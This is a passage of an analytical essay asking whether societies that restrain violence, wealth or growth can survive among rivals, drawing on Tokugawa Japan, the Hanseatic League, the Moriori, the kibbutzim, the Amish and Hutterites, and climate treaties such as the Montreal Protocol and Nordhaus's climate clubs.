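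China's wealth did not protect it, even from much poorer neighbours. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (Jones 2021) begins with a game that shows why. A rich society has 300 workers and a poor one has 100. Each divides its workers between producing wealth and fighting over it, and the two then split all the wealth in proportion to their number of fighters. Given what the other does, each does best by sending 100 people to fight. The poor society produces nothing, the rich one produces 200, and each ends up with 100. Every extra fighter reduces the output the rich society hopes to keep, while the poor one has little to lose. Jones applies the idea to Rome and the peoples on its borders, but it also fits the steppe. The Mongols had conquered all of China by 1279, and the Manchus took Beijing in 1644. Both then governed largely through Chinese officials and kept much of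 China's way of governing.

Britain was a different sort of outsider, with steamships and modern guns that defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. China had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to foreign trade, and other powers followed with demands of their own. The last dynasty fell in 1912 and decades of civil war followed, but in 1949 China became a single state again, over most of the old empire's territory. Unity had left China unprepared for an enemy like Britain at the time, but it outlasted the empires that exploited this weakness.

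European states also restrained competition within their borders. By 1700 the French crown had taken away its nobles' private armies, so a duke could no longer make war on a neighbour. The contest was between one very large bloc and several medium-sized ones that restrained their members just as firmly, the kind of opponent Bostrom's argument requires.

### Tokugawa Japan

Sixteenth-century Japan was in roughly the same condition as Hoffman's Europe. Its warlords fought for more than a century, and within a few decades of first seeing Portuguese guns they were making their own in large numbers. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military governors, until 1868.

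The Tokugawa left some 260 warlords in charge of their own domains but made it very hard for them to fight. Each lord could keep only one castle and needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another lord's family. Lords had to spend alternate years in the capital, at great expense, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home.

Limits on foreign contact were part of the same system. A lord in the southwest who traded freely with Europeans could have become rich and well armed enough to challenge the shogun. In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it also feared. After that, the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and they did so from a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Trade with China and Korea continued under supervision.

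Japan had almost no war for more than two centuries. Roads, towns and schools spread, but weapons barely changed because there was no longer a reason to improve them. Villagers still owned a great many guns, which they used to keep animals off their crops, so the popular account that the Japanese gave up the gun altogether is wrong.

The outsiders stayed away mainly because Japan was far from Europe and seemed to have little worth the trouble, and the shogun's defences had little to do with it. In 1825 the government ordered coastal lords to fire on any Western ship, but it softened the order in 1842 after hearing of China's defeats in the Opium War. In 1853 four American warships, two of them steamers, entered the bay below the capital, and their commander, Matthew Perry, promised to return for an answer. The government signed a first treaty in 1854. Under further treaties in 1858, it lost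 control of its tariffs, and foreigners who committed crimes in Japan were tried by their own consuls.

Two southwestern domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, tried to resist by force. British ships bombarded Satsuma's main town in 1863, and a fleet from four countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns the next year. Both domains responded by buying Western weapons, which they used to overthrow the shogun in 1868. The new government sent half its leaders on a tour of America and Europe to see what was worth copying. It introduced conscription and modelled its navy on Britain's. In 1876 it used gunboats to force Korea into a treaty much like the ones Japan had been made to sign, and by 1905 it had beaten both China and Russia in war.

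The new rulers kept the internal peace that had made Japan stronger, and extended it in 1871 by abolishing the domains. The lords had already been unable to fight each other, and now they had no lands or armies to fight with. Within about twenty years, the rulers also ended the isolation and the stagnation in weapons that had made Japan weaker.

The Tokugawa system lasted about 250 years, but for most of that time hardly anyone strong enough to break it tried, and it failed its first serious test. Its long survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a restrained society can last.

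### The Hanseatic League

The Hanseatic League was a bloc of merchants and towns, mostly German, that dominated trade on the Baltic and North Seas from the thirteenth century to the fifteenth. Counts of its membership at its height range from 70 to 200. Members shared trading privileges in foreign ports such as London, Bruges and Novgorod instead of bidding against one another for them, and they defended them together. If a ruler mistreated their merchants, every town was supposed to stop trading with that ruler. They also fought a war with the king of Denmark and made him accept their terms in 1370.

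Spruyt treats the Hanseatic League as one of the sovereign state's main competitors in Europe, and argues that it lost because it could not bind its members. It had no ruler and no permanent army or treasury. Towns skipped its meetings and ignored decisions that did not suit them. Its worst punishment was expulsion, which worked only while membership was worth more than what a town gained by cheating.

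When the Hanseatic League went to war with England around 1470, Cologne broke with the other towns and kept its own privileges in London. The others expelled it, then readmitted it within a few years. The Dutch, outsiders who carried goods cheaply, were a more lasting problem. Lübeck, the leading town, made its money from an overland route that Dutch ships bypassed, so it wanted to keep them out of the Baltic. Towns further east wanted to sell the Dutch their grain. The League could not have shut the Dutch out without the help of these eastern towns, which gained most from the Dutch trade.

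English negotiators wanted a list of the Hanseatic League's members, to know who was bound by an agreement and whose goods they could seize if somebody broke it. The League preferred not to give one. In 1469 its envoys told the English king's council that it was not a corporation or a company, and so could not be liable for what a single town did. The defence was clever, but it also showed the English that nobody could make promises on the League's behalf. A king could answer for his subjects, and Spruyt thinks kings therefore preferred to deal with other kings. Sovereign states spread partly because they recognised each other and excluded other kinds of organisation.

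Territorial princes took control of some of the Hanseatic League's member towns, Moscow closed its trading post at Novgorod in 1494, and England closed the one in London in 1598. The League held its last general meeting in 1669. It ended because its members found they could do at least as well without it, not because an army destroyed it.

The Dutch Republic complicates Spruyt's account. It was a loose union of seven provinces, each of which could hold up important decisions, yet it took over much of the League's trade. But it could raise taxes for a common army and navy, and one province, Holland, paid more than half the cost and so had a strong interest in making the union work. Evidently a bloc could compete with kingdoms without being one, but it needed some way of making its members pay.

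The League lost because its members gave up too little for what they valued, rather than too much, so of the three cases it is the least like the one Bostrom worries about.

### How often do states die?

If selection among states works by eliminating the losers, states should die fairly often. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted these deaths in *State Death* (2007), defining a state's death as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the roughly 200 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 died, about three quarters of them violently. Before 1945, roughly one state died violently every three years. Hardly any have since. South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest case, and Kuwait lost its independence for seven months in 1990–91.

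Even before 1945, a state's survival was a poor test of how well it was run. Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A badly governed country protected by mountains could therefore outlast a well-governed one between rivals. Some states also regained their independence after losing it. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three became independent again in 1991.

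Fazal attributes the decline after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to support. That norm restrains competition, and almost every state has formally accepted it. Weak states that spend little on their armies have survived partly because stronger ones have mostly kept to it.

Recent wars have strained the norm against conquest. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It failed to take Kyiv but declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In 2023 Azerbaijan conquered Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run territory that no country had recognised as a state, and almost all of its roughly 100,000 Armenians fled. Neither war added to Fazal's list of state deaths. They fit a pattern that the political scientist Dan Altman described in 2020, in which attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since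 1945 while seizures of smaller territories have continued. But the norm alone did not stop Russia's first advance on Kyiv, which looked like an attempt to conquer a whole country. The advance failed because Ukraine fought back with foreign weapons. If more governments come to expect such attacks, the rarity of whole-country conquest since 1945 will be a poor guide to the risks that a lightly armed state faces.

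Selection among states by death would be slow even at the old rate. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) compares about 200 nations, with a generation of about 250 years, to an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. On these figures, fewer than one nation a year reaches the end of a generation, compared with at least 15 million companies.

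Many companies close for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the owner's retirement, so the true contrast is smaller than these numbers suggest, though still very large. Luck also matters more with only 200 nations. If only two or three states have an institution, one bad harvest or one gifted general can determine whether it survives. Waring and colleagues therefore expect both selection and learning to change companies much faster than governments. They also expect companies and governments to change in different directions, because a nation has to live with the damage it does to its own territory, while a company can often leave the damage behind.

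A country might therefore keep a costly restraint for centuries, even if the same restraint would ruin a bakery within a few years.

### Losing an institution without losing the state

Japan's system of government disappeared in the 1860s, but Japan survived as a state. Most institutions that have lost out since 1800 likewise disappeared without the death of the state that had them. Prussia lost about half its territory to Napoleon in 1807, and its government responded by freeing the serfs and rebuilding the army, drawing on French ideas. The Ottoman Empire reorganised its army, courts and taxes on European lines from the 1830s onwards. China began to dismantle central planning in 1978 without having lost a war over it. Small societies without a state often had no chance to adapt, and stronger neighbours destroyed some of them outright.

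Copying is much faster than conquest. Japan went from wooden coastal boats to a navy that could sink Russia's in about fifty years, whereas iron and cavalry took three or four centuries to produce their largest empires. States can also start copying before they are defeated, as Japan did when the shogun's officials heard about the Opium War. States die too rarely for their elimination to have much selective effect, but a restraint that visibly weakens a state can still disappear within a generation through copying.

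How quickly a state gives up its restraints on competition depends on whether anyone inside it benefits from them. China's officials were closer to the First Opium War than Japan's, yet many of them resisted Western methods for decades because their careers depended on the old examinations, which the dynasty kept until 1905. Japan's reformers came from domains that the Tokugawa had kept out of power, so they had little reason to preserve the old order.

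Governments copy restraints as well as weapons. Sometimes a stronger state pressures them to, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, and sometimes the restraint seems to be working. Germany began to insure its workers against illness, accidents and old age in the 1880s. In 1908 the British minister David Lloyd George went to Germany, by then Britain's chief military rival, to study the system, and in 1911 Britain introduced its own national insurance. The idea appealed partly because the British army had turned away a worrying number of volunteers for the Boer War who were too unhealthy to fight.

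## What happened to cultures that restrained violence, wealth or growth?

A state that falls behind its rivals often has time to copy them, but smaller societies may not. The best-known example is the Moriori, the Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand.

### The Moriori and Nunuku's law

According to Moriori tradition, fighting broke out among the islands' early settlers, and a chief named Nunuku-whenua ended it by forbidding killing. Men could still settle a quarrel with staffs but had to stop at first blood, and the community ostracised anyone who broke the law. The length of this peace is uncertain. Davis and Solomon, in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, say it lasted 600 years, but they also say the islands were probably settled around 1500, which leaves little more than three centuries.

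The law probably helped the Moriori for most of that time. Their population reached about 2,000, more than the number of Māori in the whole southern part of New Zealand's South Island. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* suggests that the ban on killing may be one reason, along with plentiful edible kernels from the kopi tree. The Moriori also limited their seal hunting, killing only older animals and removing the carcasses so that the other seals would return. European sealers, who arrived in the early 1800s, killed whatever they found, and by the 1830s the seals were almost gone. The sealers also brought diseases, and by 1835 there were fewer than 1,700 Moriori.

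The Moriori's conquerors were two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. Neighbours with muskets had driven them from their homes south to the area around Wellington, where they quarrelled with their allies over land. A man who had visited the Chathams told them that the islands were full of food and the inhabitants had no weapons and did not know how to fight. In November 1835 the two tribes seized a trading ship and crossed in two trips, about 900 people in all. Most of the first 470 arrived sick, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to walk the land, a customary way of claiming it, and killed the few Moriori who resisted.

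Early in 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met and debated for three days what to do, according to the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). The young men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Nunuku's law was sacred and that nobody could set it aside. The council decided to offer peace and a share of the land. The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori got back to their villages. They killed about 300, roughly a sixth of the population, enslaved the rest, and forbade them to marry or have children. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many from disease or from what they called *kongenge*, despair. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

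It is hard to say whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the invaders had guns and long experience of war. The best time to fight would have been while the first shipload lay ill, but the Moriori did not yet know that these were enemies. The invaders had chosen the Chathams partly because they expected no resistance, so the law had harmed the Moriori even before the council met, by making their islands an attractive target.

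Britain did not protect the Moriori either. In 1836 its representative in New Zealand warned the authorities in New South Wales that the expedition would probably end in extermination or enslavement, but they did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, knowing that the Moriori were slaves, but its magistrate did not proclaim them free until 1863. In 1870 a land court gave special weight to conquests made before 1840 and awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori, most of whom had by then moved back to the mainland, as the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021) records.

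The popular story of the Moriori is wrong about their origins, their survival and their reasons for not fighting. They share the Māori's Polynesian ancestry and probably reached the Chathams from New Zealand, but New Zealand's *School Journal* taught children in 1916 and again in 1946 that they were an inferior race who had lived in New Zealand before the Māori drove them out. The Moriori also survived. Tommy Solomon, whom many people called the last Moriori, died in 1933 but left descendants, and the trust that represents Moriori had about 2,000 registered members in 2020. The council heard the case for fighting and rejected it, so the Moriori had not simply forgotten how to resist. Some of the history is still in dispute. When the settlement went through Parliament, a group descended from one of the invading tribes questioned the official account. The committee examining the *Moriori Claims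 Settlement Bill* kept the account as an accurate summary of facts agreed between the Moriori and the Crown, but the group that questioned it was not part of that agreement.

### How often small societies disappear

How strongly selection works against peaceful societies in general depends on how often societies die out, which a single conquest cannot show. New Guinea has some of the best records of this, because many small groups were still fighting each other there when ethnographers arrived. From these records, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated that between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region. Most members of these groups survived, usually scattering after a defeat and moving in with relatives elsewhere.

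A simple calculation shows how slowly this spreads a custom. Suppose that one group in ten has a custom that makes it unbeatable. A fixed share of the other groups dies out every 25 years, and the surviving groups split to fill the gaps. The custom then takes this long to reach nine groups in ten:

| Other groups dying out per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 217 | 5,400 |
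| 10% | 42 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 490 |
| 31% | 12 | 300 |

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single group-beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. Real customs do not make groups unbeatable, so most would take longer. By the same arithmetic, a custom that makes a group slightly weaker could survive for many centuries if conquest were the only pressure against it.

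Farming spread even more slowly, taking roughly 2,500 years to get from Greece to Britain, an average of about a kilometre a year. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming, which left people sicker and worse fed, the worst mistake in human history, though Assadi objects that nobody decided on it.

Differences in birth rates probably explain much of farming's spread. A woman in a band that frequently moves camp has to carry her youngest child, and typically has a baby every three or four years, while women in settled farming villages could have them closer together. If the farming population grew just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the hunter-gatherer population, the ratio of farmers to hunter-gatherers would increase twelvefold in 2,500 years. Ancient DNA shows that farming spread into Europe partly through the migration of farming families from what is now Turkey.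 But it also shows that hunter-gatherer ancestry later became more common among the farmers, so many hunter-gatherers must have joined them. Hunter-gatherers weren't a bloc, because they had not agreed to limit their numbers. Their history is still a warning to blocs that do, because a group can lose to its neighbours over a hundred generations even if its members live better than those neighbours throughout.

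Hunter-gatherers lasted longest in places that farmers could not use or reach. Distance protected the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, much as it protected Tokugawa Japan, and gave them the kind of defensive advantage that Assadi describes. Most of them lost that advantage in 1858, when Britain set up a penal colony there. The Great Andamanese, the largest group of tribes, have since fallen from several thousand members to about fifty, mainly because of disease.

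The Sentinelese still live on their own on a small island to the west. Outsiders guess that they number between 50 and 200. They are not peaceful towards visitors, and killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. But distance no longer protects them now that ships can reach the island, and bows and arrows would not stop a government that wanted it. They remain undisturbed largely because India forbids anyone to go near them, and in 2025 its police arrested an American who had landed there.

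### The kibbutzim: when the best earners leave

The Israeli kibbutzim gave up much of their restraint on wealth without being conquered. They are voluntary communities, the first founded in 1910, whose members owned everything in common and received equal incomes whatever work they did. They did not renounce violence, and their members served in Israel's army.

Kibbutzim were quite good at preventing the slacking that an economist would expect under equal pay. Members worked and ate together, so everyone knew who was idle, and nobody wanted to sit next to an idler at dinner. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* on the economist Ran Abramitzky's research, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israelis.

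Keeping talented members was harder. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) treats a kibbutz as insurance that people take out when they are young, before they know how much they will be able to earn. Those who turn out to have valuable skills could then do better elsewhere. The common property discourages them from leaving, because they would give up their share of it.

Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn 140 a year outside it and the other half 60. If everyone pools these earnings, each gets 100. The high earners will stay only if the houses, land and factories they would lose by leaving are worth at least 40 a year to each of them. If debts reduce that benefit to 20, the kibbutz has to let high earners keep 120, which leaves 80 for the others. A boom in the cities also makes equal sharing harder to sustain. If the high earners could now get 180 outside, an equal share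 would be 120, and the common property would have to be worth 60 a year to each of them to keep them.

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily, because inflation was making debts easy to repay. Then the government stopped the inflation, interest rates rose, and the kibbutzim could not pay. In the 1990s Israel's technology industry began to offer high salaries. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995, and the educated and skilled were the most likely to go. One kibbutz, Negba, went fifteen years without gaining a new member.

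The debts hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, so Abramitzky could compare them. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and were more likely to keep equal sharing. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were also more likely to keep it, by almost 20 percentage points. But wealth explained more of the difference than ideology did, and ideology had no clear effect on how many people left. Kibbutz size did not matter either. However, a kibbutz that borrowed recklessly may already have been badly run, so some of the apparent effect of debt may have come from poor management.

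By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most of the others had changed by vote, which required a 75% majority. Under the new arrangement, described in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022), members keep the salary they earn outside, or get a market wage for work inside, and pay a "kibbutz tax" that supports the old and the poorly paid. The reformed kibbutzim still redistributed income, but less than before. In surveys, their members reported a higher standard of living and a better work ethic, and their support for both unequal pay and the safety net rose. The kibbutzim were partly imitating the outside world and partly offering better terms to members who might otherwise have left.

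### The Hutterites and the Amish

The Hutterites still share property at least as fully as the old kibbutzim did. They and the Amish both come from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Christian movement, and refuse to fight in wars. Amish families own their farms and businesses separately but reject much modern technology, including cars and, in most communities, mains electricity. The Hutterites farm with large modern tractors in colonies of up to about 150 people, but restrict things like television.

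Abramitzky's model helps explain why the Hutterites have kept equal sharing. Someone who leaves a colony gets none of its property, has often had little schooling, and may know hardly anybody outside, so they have little to gain by leaving. Young kibbutz members had better prospects outside because they were well educated and had met people from the rest of the country in the army.

Both groups have grown very fast. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which keeps count of the Amish, put them at about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, so they double roughly every twenty years. Amish women have around six or seven children each, and about 85% of the children join the church as adults. With six children per woman and 85% staying, each generation is about two and a half times as large as the one before. With two children per woman and the same loyalty, each would be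 15% smaller. (Those who leave are presumably the ones who liked the rules least, so their departure may even make the rules easier to keep. In the kibbutzim, departures took away the people who paid for everyone else.)

Around 400 Hutterites settled in colonies in the Dakota Territory in the 1870s, and there are now more than 50,000, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States. Bostrom's quoted figure of nine children per woman is out of date, since Hutterite women were having about half as many by the end of the twentieth century.

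Neither group could do this without a state that tolerates it, as the Hutterites' earlier history shows. In sixteenth-century Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, nobles who valued their work sheltered them, and their numbers may have reached 20,000 by 1600. The Habsburg emperor then defeated the nobles and expelled the Hutterites in 1622. By 1767, fewer than a hundred people still lived communally. The Hutterites recovered in Russia, which excused them from military service, and left for America when Russia withdrew that promise in the 1870s. In 1918 the American army imprisoned four Hutterites who refused to serve, two of whom died, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. Hutterite beliefs changed little through all this, while their treatment by governments varied greatly.

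American law now gives the Amish unusual freedom. Congress excused most of them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. These exemptions make Amish restraint easier to maintain. The schooling exemption also makes it harder to leave, which does some harm to the children who would have liked to.

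If the Amish kept growing at their present rate, in two centuries there would be as many of them as there are Americans today. They could hardly live as they do now, because there would not be enough farmland and somebody would still have to serve in the army and the police. The Amish can safely be pacifists today because most of their fellow citizens are not pacifists and can fill those roles.

### What separates the cases

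Four conditions account for much of the difference between these communities: whether anyone could attack them, how easily members could leave, how many children they had, and whether someone stronger protected them.

| Community | Exposed to attack? | Easy for members to leave? | Birth rate | Protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori | Yes, once ships came | No | Unknown | None in 1835 | Conquest |
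| European hunter-gatherers | Yes | Yes, by joining farmers | Low | None | Gradual displacement |
| Sentinelese | Very little | No | Unknown | India | Survival in isolation |
| Kibbutzim | Yes, with the rest of Israel | Yes | Moderate | Israel | Most gave up equal sharing |
| Amish | Very little | Possible but costly | Very high | United States | Rapid growth |

Strength in one condition does not always make up for weakness in another. If the Moriori had been growing as fast as the Amish, they would have added fewer than sixty people a year, which would have made no difference in 1836. A protector cannot make people stay, as the kibbutzim found, and it cannot make up for a lack of births. The Shakers, an American sect, were also pacifists who owned their property in common, and they were tolerated by the same government as the Amish. But they were celibate and depended on converts, and their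 numbers fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to two or three today.

Protection seems to matter most, because the other conditions have time to work only if nobody destroys the group first. However, the protectors in these cases were all states with armies, so the success of the Amish is poor evidence that a peaceful bloc could survive among armed rivals without such a protector. These few cases also can't show how often restraint fails. The Amish are famous because they lasted, and most similar communities that broke up are forgotten.

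A community may lose the people it most needs when individual members leave, but a whole group can save itself by leaving together. Several times, when a protector turned against the Hutterites, whole colonies moved to another country that would take them. The Moriori could not escape this way because they lived on a small island, and the only ship there was the one that had brought the invaders.

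## Can a bloc that covers only part of the world hold out against outsiders?

The Amish do not need other Americans to give up cars, but some restraints achieve little unless outsiders adopt them too. A country that burns less coal bears the whole cost itself, while every country shares the climate benefit, including those that burn as much as ever. The economist Scott Barrett has shown why simply inviting outsiders to join a bloc of such countries tends to fail.

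### Why voluntary treaties stay small

Barrett (1998) gives an example in *A Theory of International Cooperation* with five identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 4 to itself, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it.

| Countries that cut | Gain to each that cuts | Gain to each that does not | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
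| 1 | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

A country that makes cuts alone loses 1. Two countries that sign a treaty gain 2 each, and neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop cutting and both would get nothing. But a third country gets 6 from their cuts without making any itself, and would get only 5 if it joined. The treaty therefore stays at two members, and the five countries together gain 22 out of a possible 55.

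All five could sign and threaten to scrap the treaty if anyone left, but nobody would believe them. If one country left, the other four would each gain 8 by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would carry on, and the country that left would get 12 instead of 11. The problem arises because nobody can make countries sign. Cheating plays no part, since countries in this version of the model always keep the treaties they sign.

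With 150 countries and the same costs and benefits, the treaty still has only two members and achieves 1.3% of the possible gain. If each cut cost 149 and brought every country 1, all 150 would sign, because the others would gain nothing by continuing if one left. But each country's net gain would be only 1. Barrett concludes that a voluntary treaty can include everybody only when the total gain from cooperating is small. Nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, but each sets its own target.

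Small treaties are common but not inevitable. Real countries are not identical, and the size of a treaty depends on how costs and benefits vary with the number of members. Karp and Simon (2012) identified conditions under which a treaty can be large even when the potential gains are also large.

In this example, a small penalty might be enough to change the outcome. Joining leaves a country only 1 worse off, however many have already joined, because it gets back 3 of the 4 it spends. If the two members could make every outsider lose 2, the rest would join, and the total gain would rise from 22 to 55. The members would not have to impose this penalty for long, because every country would soon have joined.

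### How much of the restricted activity moves away

Outsiders may also pollute more because the bloc pollutes less. Economists call this leakage and measure it as a share of the bloc's own cut. If the bloc cuts 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and outsiders add 27, the leakage rate is 27%.

That is also the average leakage rate across 25 modelling studies of carbon markets that Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) reviewed in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, though the estimates range from −8% to 90%. Some leakage occurs because factories move or lose customers to foreign rivals. It can also occur because a bloc that buys less coal makes coal cheaper for everyone else. A negative rate means that outsiders pollute less too, perhaps because they adopt clean technology that the bloc developed.

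Larger blocs have less carbon leakage, in which increased emissions outside the bloc offset some of the cuts made inside it. Each additional 10% of the world's emissions that a carbon market covers lowers the estimated leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

Studies of actual outcomes mostly find less leakage. Chen and colleagues reviewed trade data and found that carbon markets had no clear effect on imports and exports of goods. But the EU gave its most exposed industries many of their pollution permits free, so they had little reason to move. Investment did shift towards places without a carbon market, which may affect where factories are for decades.

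Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage in manufacturing across 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, but rates were much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Another OECD study, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimated leakage through trade at around 13% of the emission cuts in cement and steel.

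At these rates, leakage weakens a carbon price but does not cancel its effect. With 27% leakage, global emissions still fall by 73 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the bloc cuts at home. Free riding is the bigger obstacle, because outsiders would benefit from those cuts without making their own, even if no factory moved.

### Shutting outsiders out of a market

The Montreal Protocol dealt with both leakage and free riding. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed this treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed to refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-members that kept to the limits anyway could ask for an exemption.

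This blocked the obvious form of leakage, in which a chemical company moves its plant to a country outside the treaty and ships the product back. It also gave outsiders a reason to join. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it exported the kinds of goods that members were about to refuse, and it joined in 1992. Each new member strengthened the threat to countries still outside, because they had fewer countries to trade with.

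The treaty also offered poorer countries rewards. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined, a first for an environmental treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs succeeded under unusually favourable conditions. Barrett argues that the ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a few of them made most of the world's CFCs. The treaty also could not take effect until countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. Its founders were a minority of countries but had most of the market, so their success is weaker evidence about blocs that start small.

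Cheating continued even after every country had joined the Montreal Protocol. Production of CFC-11, one of the main chemicals it covers, should have stopped worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China, where investigators had already found foam makers using the chemical illegally. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

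The illicit producers lost partly because they could not hide the CFC-11 they released. The gas stays in the air for about fifty years, and scientists can measure tiny amounts of it from far away. Even so, they needed several years to notice the increase in emissions and trace part of it to a source, and the rest remains harder to trace.

### A climate club with an entrance fee

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for rich countries, had no penalty for countries that stayed out. The economist William Nordhaus compared it to a club whose benefits non-members could also enjoy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a small tariff on all imports from countries without one.

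His model divides the world into 15 regions and lets each decide whether to join. Suppose that the club's carbon price is $25 a tonne and all the other rich countries have joined. The United States then faces these annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars:

| | If it joins | If it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | Stay out, by 8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | Join, by 44.1 |

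Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price, and when Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original members already in the club, they all left. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to bring every region in. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit. But at $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and lower tariffs achieved very little, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while a given tariff costs an outsider the same amount.

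Members also have a selfish reason to keep charging the tariff, whereas scrapping a treaty would hurt the countries that did it. A large group of buyers can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of their sales.

But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders will not retaliate against a climate club's tariffs, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Angry outsiders might well ignore such a law. Most of the American gain from joining also comes from charging tariffs on countries that are still outside, so that part would disappear if they all joined. Nordhaus also warns that a climate club could endanger the trading system, which took decades of negotiation to build.

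In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025), a climate club that imposed tariffs on outsiders still worked when they retaliated with their own, but its success depended on who founded it. If the EU and the United States started the club, every country would join at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, which would cut world emissions by 18.6%. If China was also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. The EU by itself could achieve about one third of that ideal cut.

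These estimates are for governments that consider only national income. A government might also refuse to join out of pride, because it fears losing coal miners' votes, or because it doubts that the founders would keep the tariff after their next election.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has chosen a milder penalty. Since 1 January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge follows the price that European producers pay in the EU's carbon market, which came to €75.28 a tonne in the second quarter, as Finnish Customs reported in *The second quarterly price of CBAM certificates for 2026 has been published* (2026). (CBAM is short for "carbon border adjustment mechanism".)

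Importers have not paid anything yet. They will buy certificates for their 2026 imports from February 2027 and must hand them over by the end of September (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Their bills will be small at first because they get a discount to match the free permits that European producers still receive, which the EU is phasing out by 2034.

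Border taxes of this kind do much less than a club would. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even well-designed ones would remove only 3.4% of the extra emissions that free riding causes. One reason is that they don't tax goods that are never exported. Nordhaus notes that such a tax would barely affect American coal power, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the tax also depends on the average emissions of a national industry, so no single factory can lower its bill by becoming cleaner. The EU's charge is better in this respect because it accepts verified figures from individual plants.

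Exporters can also lower their bills without polluting less. *Steelmakers rework production, strengthen compliance as CBAM kicks in* (Kumar, 2026) quotes an executive at a large Indian steelmaker that sends steel from electric furnaces to Europe and from its more polluting blast furnaces elsewhere. If a company only changes which customer gets which steel, the EU's imports look cleaner while world emissions stay the same. Officials call this resource shuffling.

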